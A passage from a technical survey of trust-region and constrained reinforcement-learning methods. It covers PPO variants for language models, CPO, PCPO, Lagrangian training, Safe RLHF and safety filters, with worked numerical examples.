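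Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the flat section with a quadratic penalty:

rA − |A| (r − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at r = 1 + ε, beyond which the gradient pulls the ratio back. In experiments that reused each batch of answers many times, GRPO, a variant of PPO that calculates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt, became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The quadratic version learned more slowly but stayed stable for longer and matched GRPO's accuracy on reasoning tests. In a separate experiment on training from human preferences, it reduced the loss of general capabilities from 12–16% to 4–5%. But the penalty still depends on the ratio. With ε = 0.2, it is about 24,500 times the size of the advantage for the token whose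 probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, and 0.09 times for the one whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

Changing ε does not solve the problem either. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that with ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 can gain at most 0.016. To let it gain 0.4, ε would have to be 5, and a token at 0.8 could then nominally gain 4, though it has only 0.2 left to gain. BandPO instead gives each token its own interval, from the smallest to the largest ratio it could have under any distribution in the trust region. Li and colleagues proved that at these extremes, all the other tokens keep their relative proportions, so the ratio r determines the whole distribution and each end of the interval can be found by solving one equation in r. For total variation, the ends are 1 ± δ/p, where p is the old probability, as long as the new probability stays between 0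 and 1. With δ = 0.1, a token at 0.08 can reach 0.18 and one at 0.8 can reach 0.9.

BandPO outperformed fixed clipping on mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But keeping the sampled token's probability within an interval does not confine the rest of the distribution. The other tokens' probabilities can change greatly even when the sampled token's stays the same.

### Masks based on divergence

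Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a token's contribution to the gradient. DPPO drops it only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the old and new distributions at that point in the text already exceeds δ.

Computing the full divergence over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version distinguishes only the sampled token from all the others. Its total variation is |p_new − p_old|, which is 0.0099 for the rare token in the earlier example and 0.19 for the common one. Limiting this difference is the same test as BandPO's interval for total variation. The top-K version also tracks the K most likely tokens separately and groups the rest together.

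This kind of mask does not guarantee the improvement bound. It acts only after the divergence has passed δ, so a single step can overshoot, and it does not bring the policy back. Even when the mask blocks a token's update, updates for other tokens can still change the distribution at that position. The bound also depends on the largest divergence in any state, but the mask covers only the states in the recorded responses. Finally, both approximations are lower bounds on the true divergence. For example, if the sampled token's probability stays at 0.4 while 0.3 moves from one other token to another, the binary measure is 0 but the true total variation is 0.3.

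Masks nevertheless made training much more stable. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to 100%. Stability also depended on the centre of the region, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. DPPO was stable when it measured divergence from the probabilities used to generate the responses, but it collapsed when it used the ones recalculated by the training software.

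They traced the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, in which training on a poorly scored answer had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilised an otherwise unlimited method, but blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.5 is about 500 times too loose for the bound to be useful. The experiments therefore support preventing rare, very large changes, but they do not show that training stayed within the range where the theorem guarantees improvement.

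### Projecting each distribution

Otto and colleagues worked with Gaussian policies, which draw actions from a bell curve, and enforced the trust region by projecting the policy back into it separately in each state. They limited the squared distance between the old and new means, measured in old standard deviations. If the vehicle's mean braking command is 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the proposed mean is 6 and the limit is 0.25, the projected mean is 4.5. They projected the spread separately, using the KL divergence or one of two other distance measures. In their 2021 tests, all three versions performed about as well as PPO or better, and the size of the policy's changes stayed almost constant. In principle the limit applied to every state, but they could enforce it only in the states they sampled.

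Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, extended the idea to language models. Let π_old be the old distribution over the next token and π̃ the one that the updated network proposes. TROLL finds the distribution π that solves

minimise D(π ‖ π̃) subject to D(π ‖ π_old) ≤ δ

The new distribution comes first in the limit, the reverse of TRPO's order. If π̃ is already within the limit, it stays as it is. Otherwise, introduce a multiplier λ for the limit and set the derivative with respect to each token's probability to zero:

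(1 + λ) log π = log π̃ + λ log π_old + constant

Dividing by 1 + λ and taking exponentials gives

π ∝ π_old^(λ/(1+λ)) · π̃^(1/(1+λ))

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. When λ is 0 it equals the proposal, and as λ grows it approaches the old policy. Only λ remains to be found. Substituting the solution back gives the dual problem, which is to maximise

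−(1 + λ) log Z(λ) − λδ over λ ≥ 0

where Z(λ) is the sum of the unscaled probabilities. This function is concave, and its slope is D(π ‖ π_old) − δ, so the maximum is where the projected distribution lies exactly on the boundary. However large the vocabulary is, the search involves a single number.

Suppose there are two tokens, with old probabilities (0.9, 0.1), proposed probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and δ = 0.05.

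| λ | Result | Divergence from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.09 |
| 1.6 | (0.79, 0.21) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (0.84, 0.16) | 0.02 |

At λ = 1, the weights are equal, so the odds are √(0.9 × 0.5) to √(0.1 × 0.5), or 3 to 1, which is still too far from the old policy. λ = 3 keeps the policy closer to the old one than necessary, and searching between these values gives a λ of about 1.6. The second token's probability then roughly doubles, whereas PPO with ε = 0.2 would stop rewarding increases once the probability reached 0.12. The projection is also differentiable, so tokens outside the region can still contribute to learning.

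Qwen3, one of the model families Becker and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, too many to store and project at every position. TROLL therefore keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping when they cover all but 0.00001 of the probability or when it reaches 64, and always includes the token the model produced. This usually leaves 5 to 10 tokens. Becker and colleagues calculate that, with their settings for Qwen3, the resulting error in the divergence is about one hundredth of the limit.

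TROLL generally improved success rates over clipping by 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and by 7 to 18 points on programming. With GRPO and Qwen3-8B, for instance, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 64.0% to 69.1%. With another algorithm, GSPO, training diverged under clipping and accuracy on the same problems was zero, but it reached 70.6% with TROLL. A few combinations showed no gain or a slight loss. TROLL and clipping restrained roughly the same share of tokens, so the improvement did not come simply from restraining more of them. All the models tested were dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, and the largest had 14 billion parameters.

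The projection alone does not keep the network inside the region. In the two-token example, training uses (0.79, 0.21), but the network itself still outputs (0.5, 0.5), which is what users will receive. Keeping the projection permanently would take a lot of computation, because it depends on the old policy, which would itself depend on an earlier projection, and so on back to the start of training. Otto and colleagues therefore added a regression term that pulls the network's output towards its projection, and TROLL does the same. The term is a penalty, so the network can still end up outside the region. In the next round, TROLL centres the trust region on this unprojected output.

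### Limiting change and limiting risk

A trust region around the latest policy limits the change in each update, but it doesn't make the policy safe. If each update may have a divergence of up to 0.05, four updates can lower the probability of hard braking from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1, although a direct change from 0.5 to 0.1 would have a divergence of 0.51. The small changes can add up because the region moves with the policy. The improvement bound covers only reward, so if the reward doesn't depend on the obstacle, it can rise with every update while the policy becomes more dangerous.

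A region with a fixed centre can limit risk if the policy at the centre is known to be safe. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from such a base policy and train a new one to do the task better, subject to

π_task(a | s) ≤ α π_base(a | s) for every action and state

where α is at least 1. The probability of any particular episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Switching policies multiplies each action's factor by at most α and leaves the environment's factors unchanged. Over T steps, no episode can become more than α^T times as likely. Adding up all the unsafe episodes gives

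P_task(violation) ≤ α^T · P_base(violation)

The proof needs no model of the environment, as long as the environment stays the same. (For continuous actions, the same argument holds with probability densities.)

This limit resembles the upper half of PPO's clipping and is just as strict with rare actions. The proof here depends on that strictness, which Qi and colleagues regard as a flaw in clipping because it slows learning. Suppose the base policy takes a dangerous action with a probability of one in a million. A policy that raises this probability to 0.009 has a KL divergence of 0.009 from the base policy, which is within the 0.01 limit used in the TRPO experiments, even though the action is now 9,000 times as likely. With α = 1.12, the action's probability could rise to at most 1.12 in a million.

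Cloete and colleagues estimate the base policy's risk of failure from test episodes. If N independent episodes all pass, the risk is at most x with confidence 1 − (1 − x)^N, and a longer formula covers cases where some fail. In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes gave an upper bound of 0.009 on this risk, with a one in 10 million chance that the bound was wrong.

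They then enforced the ratio limit by projecting the task policy at every time step. They ran only the projected policy, both during training and afterwards, so the policy in use always meets the limit, unlike in TROLL. Both policies were Gaussian, and the projected policy has to be narrower than the base policy, because the ratio would grow without limit in the tails of a wider one. A base policy with more varied actions generally leaves more room for improvement.

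Raising α improves performance but weakens the guarantee. With episodes of at most 21 steps, increasing α from 1 to 1.12 raised the bound on violations from 0.009 to about 0.1 and cut the robot's average number of steps to the goal from 14.0 to 13.7. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 1 and guaranteed nothing. In practice, the policies were much safer than the bound guaranteed. Based on 1,000 test episodes at each setting, Cloete and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than about 0.025 up to α = 1.25. For policies trained with the projection in place, the figure was the same even at α = 100, where they took 12.0 steps on average. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and projected only afterwards took 11.3 steps at α = 100 but failed far more often.

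The bound is this conservative because it assumes that every action in an unsafe episode becomes α times as likely, and the effect compounds with each step. Cloete and colleagues had already made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual to keep T small. With the same base risk of 0.009, α could be at most about 1.024 to keep the bound below 0.1 over 100 steps, and at most about 1.0024 over 1,000 steps.

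## Raising reward under a cost limit

Most methods for constrained MDPs, unlike a ratio limit around a safe policy, measure cost during training and try to raise reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit B. Some apply the limit as a constraint on every update, while others add a penalty for cost to the objective and adjust its weight during training.

### The CPO step

An algorithm that enforces the limit at every update has to predict the cost of a policy that nobody has run yet. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (the algorithm is CPO for short) predicts it the way TRPO predicts reward, by assuming that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. For small changes Δ in the weights, both predictions are close to straight lines, and the update becomes

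maximise gᵀΔ subject to v + qᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

As in TRPO, g is the gradient of the reward estimate and the last condition is the trust region. The vector q is the gradient of the predicted cost, and v is the old policy's expected cost minus B, so a negative v means that there is slack. With a multiplier λ for the cost limit and another, μ, for the trust region, the solution is

Δ = H⁻¹(g − λq) / μ

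Only two numbers remain to be found, however many weights the network has, and with a single cost limit they have a closed-form solution.

In an invented example, a policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix and δ = ½, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The other values are g = (1, 1), q = (1, 0) and a slack of 0.1. TRPO would take the step (0.707, 0.707), which exceeds the slack by 0.607. Shrinking that step until it fits gives (0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of only 0.2. CPO raises the first weight by 0.1, the most the cost limit allows, and raises the second, which doesn't affect cost, as far as the trust region allows. Its step is (0.1, √(1 − 0.1²)), or about (0.1, 0.995), with a predicted gain of 1.095. Here λ is about 0.90, so another 0.01 of slack would add about 0.009 to the gain.

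Now suppose the policy is already 1.2 over the limit. The first weight would have to fall by at least 1.2, but no step can be longer than 1, so no step in the region is feasible. In general this happens when v is positive and v² exceeds 2δ qᵀH⁻¹q (here, 1.44 against 1). CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces predicted cost the most:

Δ = −√(2δ / qᵀH⁻¹q) · H⁻¹q

In the example, this step is (−1, 0), which lowers the excess cost to 0.2 and the predicted reward by 1. If the gradients stay the same, the next update is feasible again, and the step (−0.2, 0.980) brings the cost down to the limit while raising reward by 0.78.

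### Why the cost still goes over the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that a policy produced by a feasible update, solved exactly, exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions change expected future cost in the worst state. With the settings used in the 2017 experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this comes to about 5,600 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is below about 0.04. A stricter version of the update adds a penalty for divergence to the predicted cost and would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps would be very small when γ is close to 1.

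The straight-line approximation causes some violations. Suppose the true change in cost is Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two weights. The step (0.1, 0.995) then raises the cost by 0.397, about four times the slack. CPO estimates the cost of each step from the recorded episodes and shortens the step if the estimate is too high. This check accounts for some of the curvature, but not for the cost of states that only the new policy visits.

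Sampling noise can also make a policy that exceeds the cost limit look safe. In one 2017 task, a simulated humanoid had a cost limit of 10, and each update used 50,000 steps from episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or 50 full episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 10, their average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of 1.4. A policy with a true expected cost of 11 would then average below the limit in about a quarter of batches.

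The estimate of future cost can also be systematically wrong, because it comes partly from a trained network. With the more complex robots, one setting of the estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. When the policy is over the limit, an exaggerated gradient makes too small a correction seem sufficient. If the excess is 0.2 and the estimate of q is (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), CPO lowers the first weight by 0.1 and removes only half the excess. To provide a safety margin, the cost used in the experiments included a prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, which made up for nearly all of CPO's errors.

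Another mismatch is that CPO's prediction uses discounted costs over an endless episode, while most benchmarks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode of fixed length. Setting γ = 1 to remove the discount isn't possible, because the prediction divides by 1 − γ. Suppose an update replaces a cost of 10 on the first of 100 steps with a cost of 25 on the last. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total falls from 10 to 9.2, although the plain sum rises from 10 to 25.

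Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, found that even in a simple task the standard prediction could be off by more than the change it was meant to predict. They use a differentiable simulator, which can compute how each state depends on the previous state and action. This lets them trace the gradient of the plain sum back through the episode. The prediction is still linear, but its error is at most ½ε‖Δ‖², where ε bounds the curvature of the cost along the step. In the curved example above, ε is 0.6 and the step has length 1, so the bound is 0.3 and the actual error is 0.297. Halving the step would cut the bound to a quarter. They therefore limit the length of the step in weight space, rather than the KL divergence, and adapt the limit during training. The method requires a differentiable simulator or a learned model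 of the environment.

### Projection and safe trust regions

CPO's recovery step does not use the reward at all. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with an algorithm called PCPO, which takes the ordinary TRPO step first and then projects the result onto the set of weights whose predicted cost is within the limit. PCPO always produces an update, even when CPO's problem is infeasible.

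In the example with a slack of 0.1, PCPO projects the TRPO step (0.707, 0.707) to (0.1, 0.707). Its predicted gain is 0.807, lower than CPO's 1.095, because the projection shortens the step without using the freed distance to move further in the second direction. When the policy is 1.2 over the limit, PCPO's step is (−1.2, 0.707). This removes the whole predicted excess and lowers predicted reward by 0.49, compared with 1 for CPO's recovery step. But the step is 1.39 long, well outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable. This is why the bound that Yang and colleagues prove on the remaining violation grows with the initial excess.

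PCPO's projection can minimise either the distance in weights or the KL divergence. In the 2020 tests, the distance in weights gave better compliance with the limit, and the KL divergence gave steadier gains in reward. Overall, PCPO had less than a third as many violations as earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward.

In both CPO and PCPO, the limit has no effect until a step would cross it. With a slack of 1, CPO would still take TRPO's step of (0.707, 0.707), straight towards the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the measure of distance so that the trust region contains only policies with a predicted cost within the limit. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, uses

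distance = KL divergence + β[φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m)a]

where m is the slack, a is the predicted increase in cost, and φ is a barrier function, for which they chose φ(x) = x log x. A step that is predicted to use more than the slack has an infinite distance, so no trust region can include it.

For small steps, this adds (β/m)qqᵀ to the matrix H. With β = 1 and a slack of 1, the diagonal of H in the example changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the proposed step is (0.408, 0.816), which already turns away from the limit. With a slack of 0.1, the diagonal is (11, 1) and the proposed step is (0.087, 0.957). These steps come from a quadratic approximation that is finite everywhere, so they can cross the limit. If the reward gradient were (1, 0), the proposed step would raise the cost by 0.30 with only 0.1 of slack. C-TRPO therefore also needs a line search that calculates the distance without this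 approximation and shortens the step.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm never breaks the limit if it starts from a safe policy, but this version requires the exact expected cost of policies that nobody has run. They also prove that a continuous-time version stays safe and converges to the best safe policy if the weights can represent every policy. The practical algorithm uses estimates, so it can leave the safe set. When it does, it reduces cost alone until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, then resumes raising reward. Without the gap between the limit and this lower threshold, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

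C-TRPO was compared with nine other algorithms on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks in simulation, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Safety during training was measured by cost regret, which is the amount by which expected cost exceeded the limit, summed over all updates.

| Task | CPO reward | C-TRPO reward | CPO regret | C-TRPO regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 |
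| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Car, buttons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| Point robot, goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Racing car, circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

C-TRPO cut regret by 70% or more on three of the locomotion tasks and by about a third on the racing-car task, with almost the same reward. On the other four tasks it made little difference or did slightly worse. PCPO's regret on the ant task was 251, about the same as C-TRPO's, but its reward was only 1,710, although it had done well on other tasks in the 2020 tests. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same 80% recovery rule, its regret fell but stayed above C-TRPO's without the rule, so the new trust region accounts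 for part of the improvement. Adding noise to the cost estimates increased C-TRPO's regret.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves a policy towards the feasible set gradually rather than in a single update, because early in training there is little information about where the limit lies, and projecting onto a badly estimated set can do harm. It first solves a surrogate problem for an improved policy that is not yet represented by a network, and the solution is guaranteed to move towards the feasible set. It then trains the network to imitate that solution. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and report that even their simplest version matched or beat highly tuned alternatives.

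Suppose each update halves the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit. A policy that starts 1.2 over the limit would be 0.6 over after one update and less than 0.01 over after seven, and would break the limit throughout. If imperfect imitation also added 0.05 to the cost at each update, the excess would settle at 0.1 instead of zero.

### Lagrangian training and its oscillation

Lagrangian, or primal-dual, training puts a price on cost. It uses the function

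L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − B)

where J_C is the expected cost. One update changes θ to raise L, and the next changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(θ) − B))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over the cost limit and falls while it is under. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. CPO also has a multiplier but recalculates it from scratch at every update, whereas here λ depends on the whole history of violations.

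That history causes oscillation. Consider the problem "maximise θ subject to θ ≤ 0", whose solution is θ = 0 with λ = 1. Here L = θ − λθ, so with small steps of equal size θ changes at the rate 1 − λ and λ changes at the rate θ. Starting from θ = 0 and λ = 0, the solution after time t is

θ = sin t, λ = 1 − cos t

The pair (θ, λ) circles the point (0, 1) without getting any closer. While λ is below 1, θ rises. When λ passes 1, θ starts to fall, but it is still well above the limit, so λ keeps rising and pushes θ too far below it. θ is above the limit for half of every cycle and peaks at 1. The averages over a cycle match the solution, θ = 0 and λ = 1, but training never reaches it. Larger steps make the cycling worse. With steps of 0.1 in both variables, a small circle around the solution widens by about 37% per turn, until the requirement that λ can't be negative stops the growth.

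The 2017 CPO experiments included a Lagrangian method with the same trust region as CPO. It kept a four-legged robot roughly within its cost limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, when the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could reduce reward substantially.

A standard remedy comes from control engineering. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) calculates λ from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the rate at which the violation is changing. Ordinary Lagrangian training uses only the accumulated part. Adding K times the current violation to λ turns the example into

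θ″ + Kθ′ + θ = 0

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction K. With K = 0 it oscillates forever. With K = 2 and the same starting point, θ = te⁻ᵗ, which rises to 0.37 and then falls back towards 0 without oscillating. The derivative part raises the price as soon as cost begins to climb, which slows θ down.

The augmented Lagrangian has much the same effect because it subtracts a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(J_C − B)², from L. (For a limit of the form "at most B", the penalty switches off once the policy is far enough below the limit.) Replacing λ with λ + ρ(J_C − B) would give the same update for θ, so ρ plays the same role as K. Ramirez and colleagues needed this kind of damping for their cosine problem. Both methods stop the oscillation, but neither keeps training safe. In the example with K = 2, θ approaches the limit but stays above it throughout.

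In tests by Milosevic and colleagues, on all eight tasks the PID method had lower cost regret than two Lagrangian methods without PID. But on the racing-car task, its reward was 8.1, compared with 30.9 and 34.6 for the others.

### What the zero duality gap guarantees

Much of the case for pricing cost rests on the theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, which has four main premises:

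- Rewards and costs at each step are bounded.
- The objective and the limits all concern expected discounted totals.
- Some policy satisfies every limit with a margin to spare, which is the Slater condition.
- The choice is among all randomised policies, with any distribution over actions in each state.

Under these premises, the best reward within the limits equals the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of the maximum of L over policies. Mixing the occupation measures of two policies averages their rewards and their costs in the same proportions, so the best reward is a concave function of the limit. Together with the Slater condition, this concavity proves the equality.

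The theorem doesn't extend to almost-sure or chance limits, because the occupation measure shows how often costs occur on average but not whether they fall in one episode or many. It also doesn't extend to a fixed choice among a few policies. If the vehicle in the earlier driving example must use only one of the slow, moderate and fast policies, the best reward within the limit is 4, but the Lagrangian value is still 5, which leaves a gap of 1.

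The theorem's authors also bound the gap that a network's limited capacity leaves. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε. The constant also depends on the multipliers and on 1/(1 − γ), because small errors in each action accumulate over time. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, their bound on the total difference between the two occupation measures is 1, half the largest difference possible. (Returns equal sums over these measures divided by 1 − γ, so for unscaled returns the gap seems to need another factor of 1/(1 − γ) beyond the stated bound.)

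*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* also acknowledges that most networks in use are not flexible enough for this result, since they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution. Such a policy can't choose randomly between steering left and steering right of an obstacle. In the paper's 2019 test, a simulated robot had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Making the policy treat neighbouring positions alike widened the duality gap, and the coarsest version couldn't learn to complete the task.

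As the driving example showed, the right multiplier alone doesn't pick out a feasible policy, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the theorem makes constrained reinforcement learning look no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the search for the right multipliers. Updating the multiplier during training doesn't solve the problem either. With α = 0.08 and a start at λ = 0, the fast policy scores highest at first, and its excess cost of 5 raises λ by 0.4 per update until λ reaches 1.2. There the slow policy scores highest and λ returns to 0.8, where the fast policy scores highest again, so training keeps alternating between the two. The average cost over each pair of updates is 5, as required, but stopping training gives either a policy that earns nothing or one that costs twice the limit.

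Such behaviour does not contradict the convergence theorem for this procedure, which concerns the value of the Lagrangian and not the cost of the last policy. One remedy is to save the policies from many updates and pick one at random before each episode. Another is to give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ while the vehicle is in use. Either can bring the average cost within the limit, but some episodes will still exceed it.

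### Lagrangian training for language models

Safe RLHF applies Lagrangian training to language models. It trains the model on helpfulness minus λ times harm, and raises λ when the average harm score of the responses is above the limit. The KL term in its objective, which keeps the model near the reference model π_ref, also breaks ties between policies. For each λ, exactly one policy is best:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

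When there is no duality gap, the constrained optimum maximises L at the right multiplier λ, so it must be this policy. Finding that λ therefore gives a feasible policy when we optimise over whole distributions over responses.

The smaller β is, the more precisely one has to find λ. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model. The harmful one has R = 1 and C = 1, and the harmless one has R = 0 and C = −1. At λ = 0.5, both have the same score after the penalty, so each keeps a probability of 0.5 and the average cost is exactly 0. If λ is 0.49, the harmful answer's probability rises to 0.505 with β = 1, but to 0.88 with β = 0.01. A weak KL term therefore brings back the abrupt switching of the driving example. Even at the right λ, half the answers are harmful, which is the compensation problem described earlier.

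Later methods change the penalty as well as the limit. RePO (Peng et al., 2024) penalises only harmful responses and never lowers λ. In the example of maximising θ subject to θ ≤ 0, it applies the penalty λθ only when θ is positive. As before, θ rises to 1 and returns to 0 with λ at 2, but it then stays there, because the penalty pushes it down when it is above 0 and the reward pushes it up when it is below. λ doesn't have to come down again, since safe behaviour isn't penalised. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to the average cost and fixes λ in advance. In the example, any fixed λ above 1 holds θ at the limit, give or take the size of a step.

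*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids oscillation by searching only for λ. The average cost under π_λ never rises as λ increases, so bisection can find the right value. In practice, there are too many possible responses to list, so the average cost has to be estimated from a sample, which may miss a rare but very harmful response.

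## Restricting a policy's outputs to a safe set

A limit on average cost does not restrict individual actions. To restrict them, engineers can add a safety filter, like the one that corrected the delivery vehicle's braking commands, or build the restriction into the last layer of the policy network, so that the network can output only permitted actions.

### Safe now and safe later

An action can break no rule now and still make a later violation unavoidable. If the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 13 metres from its line, and doesn't brake for one second, it will then be 3 metres from the line but need 6.25 metres to stop. Its safe action set therefore starts at a command of 2, although every command from 0 to 8 is safe for the moment.

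*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) uses one function, h, for the original constraint and another, s, for the safe action set. The original constraint, h(x, u) ≤ 0 for state x and action u, must hold at every step. The safe action set is defined by s(x, u) ≤ 0, and a system that satisfies this condition at every step will also satisfy the original constraint at every step. A filter needs s, which is usually much harder to find than h.

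One way to find it is reachability analysis, which works out the states from which the system can be kept safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, these are the states in which the stopping distance, v²/16 at speed v, is no longer than the distance to the line. From any state in this set, some action leads to another state in the set, a property called control invariance. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the set. Markgraf and colleagues computed such sets for a pendulum and a quadrotor, allowing for any disturbance up to a stated size. They described the sets as zonotopes (a centre plus bounded multiples of fixed vectors) so that linear conditions would be enough to prove that one set lies inside another. One zonotope can lie inside another without meeting these conditions, so the filter may reject some safe actions.

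A control barrier function gives each state a safety margin and limits how fast the margin may shrink. The vehicle's margin could be the distance to the line minus the stopping distance, which is 13 − 6.25 = 6.75 metres. If it may lose all of this margin in the next second, braking at 2 m/s² is enough. If it may lose at most half, it must brake at about 4.5 m/s² or harder. The second rule allows fewer actions, but the vehicle approaches the line more gradually.

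Before each action, robust predictive control searches for a backup policy that would keep the system safe afterwards, rather than computing the safe set in advance. For each later step, the controller predicts a region that should contain every state the system could reach under that policy, and checks the original constraint throughout the region. The action is allowed if a backup policy passes this check.

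All three methods depend on a model of the system, and a wrong model can void the guarantee, as in the wet-brakes example. The simulation in Gros and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. A point had to stay within a circle of radius 1. At each step, the real system rotated the point by 20 degrees and added noise of at most 0.1, while the controller's model rotated it by 25 degrees and moved it 10% further out. The formula for the predicted region, as written, accounts for the noise but not for the error in the model. Near the edge of the circle, that error is about 0.14 per step, which is more than the maximum noise.

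### The nearest safe action may not be the best one

For a policy that proposes the action π(x), the filter solves the projection problem

minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² over u, subject to s(x, u) ≤ 0

The result is safe if s is right, but Gros and colleagues point out that it need not be optimal. Suppose an action has two parts, u₁ and u₂, and the long-run cost to be minimised is

Q(u) = (u₁ − 2)² + (u₁ − 2)u₂ + u₂²

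Without a constraint, the best action is (2, 0), with a cost of 0. If safety requires u₁ ≤ 1, projection gives (1, 0), with a cost of 1, but the best safe action is (1, 0.5), with a cost of 0.75. Projection doesn't find this action because it changes only u₁, and the best value of u₂ depends on u₁.

If the algorithm has learned Q itself, as in Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe set. The restriction is necessary even if the learned Q is accurate for safe actions. The system never tries unsafe actions, so the learned Q has no data for them and may be lowest there.

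An algorithm that adjusts the policy by following a gradient has to include the derivative of the projection. For linear constraints, this is a matrix M that keeps movements along the boundary and removes movements across it. In the example, M removes changes in u₁ and keeps changes in u₂. At the projected action (1, 0), the slope of Q is −2 in u₁ and −1 in u₂. Without M, training would push the proposed u₁ further beyond the limit, which has no effect on the executed action but changes weights that the policy also uses in other states. With M, only u₂ rises, until it reaches 0.5. On a curved boundary, M also shortens movements along it. If the safe set is a circle of radius 1 and the proposal is 3 from the centre, a small sideways movement of the proposal moves the projected action only a third as far.

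Correcting the gradient removes the bias but not the second problem with projection, which is that different proposals can become the same action. For example, (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) both become (1, 0.2). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the best action were (0.5, 0.2), well inside the safe set, the policy could not detect this from small changes in u₁ around either proposal, because they have no effect on what the vehicle does. The problem is worse at a corner of the safe set, where small changes in either coordinate have no effect. This happens at (2, 3), which becomes (1, 1) if u₂ must also be at most 1.

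Random policies partly avoid this problem. Suppose the vehicle draws its braking command from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the filter projects it onto the interval from 2 to 8. About 69% of the commands become exactly 2, but the algorithm can learn from the rest what happens with harder braking. Gros and colleagues proved that the policy gradient is unbiased if the algorithm evaluates the derivative of the log-probability at the command before projection and the advantage at the command after it. An unbiased gradient can still be useless if the policy almost never samples harder braking. With a mean of −3, only about one command in 3.5 million would be above 2.

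### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

During training, engineers can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the policy proposes an action and learns only from what happens next. Alternatively, they can make it the last layer of the policy and pass gradients back through it. Both options make the executed actions equally safe, so the choice affects only learning and performance.

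Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same in both versions, since a policy can always propose any safe action directly. They also proved that some algorithms produce exactly the same updates in both. These algorithms use stochastic policies and a critic (a network that predicts future return) that takes only the state as input, not the action. A2C, which they included in their experiments, is one of them.

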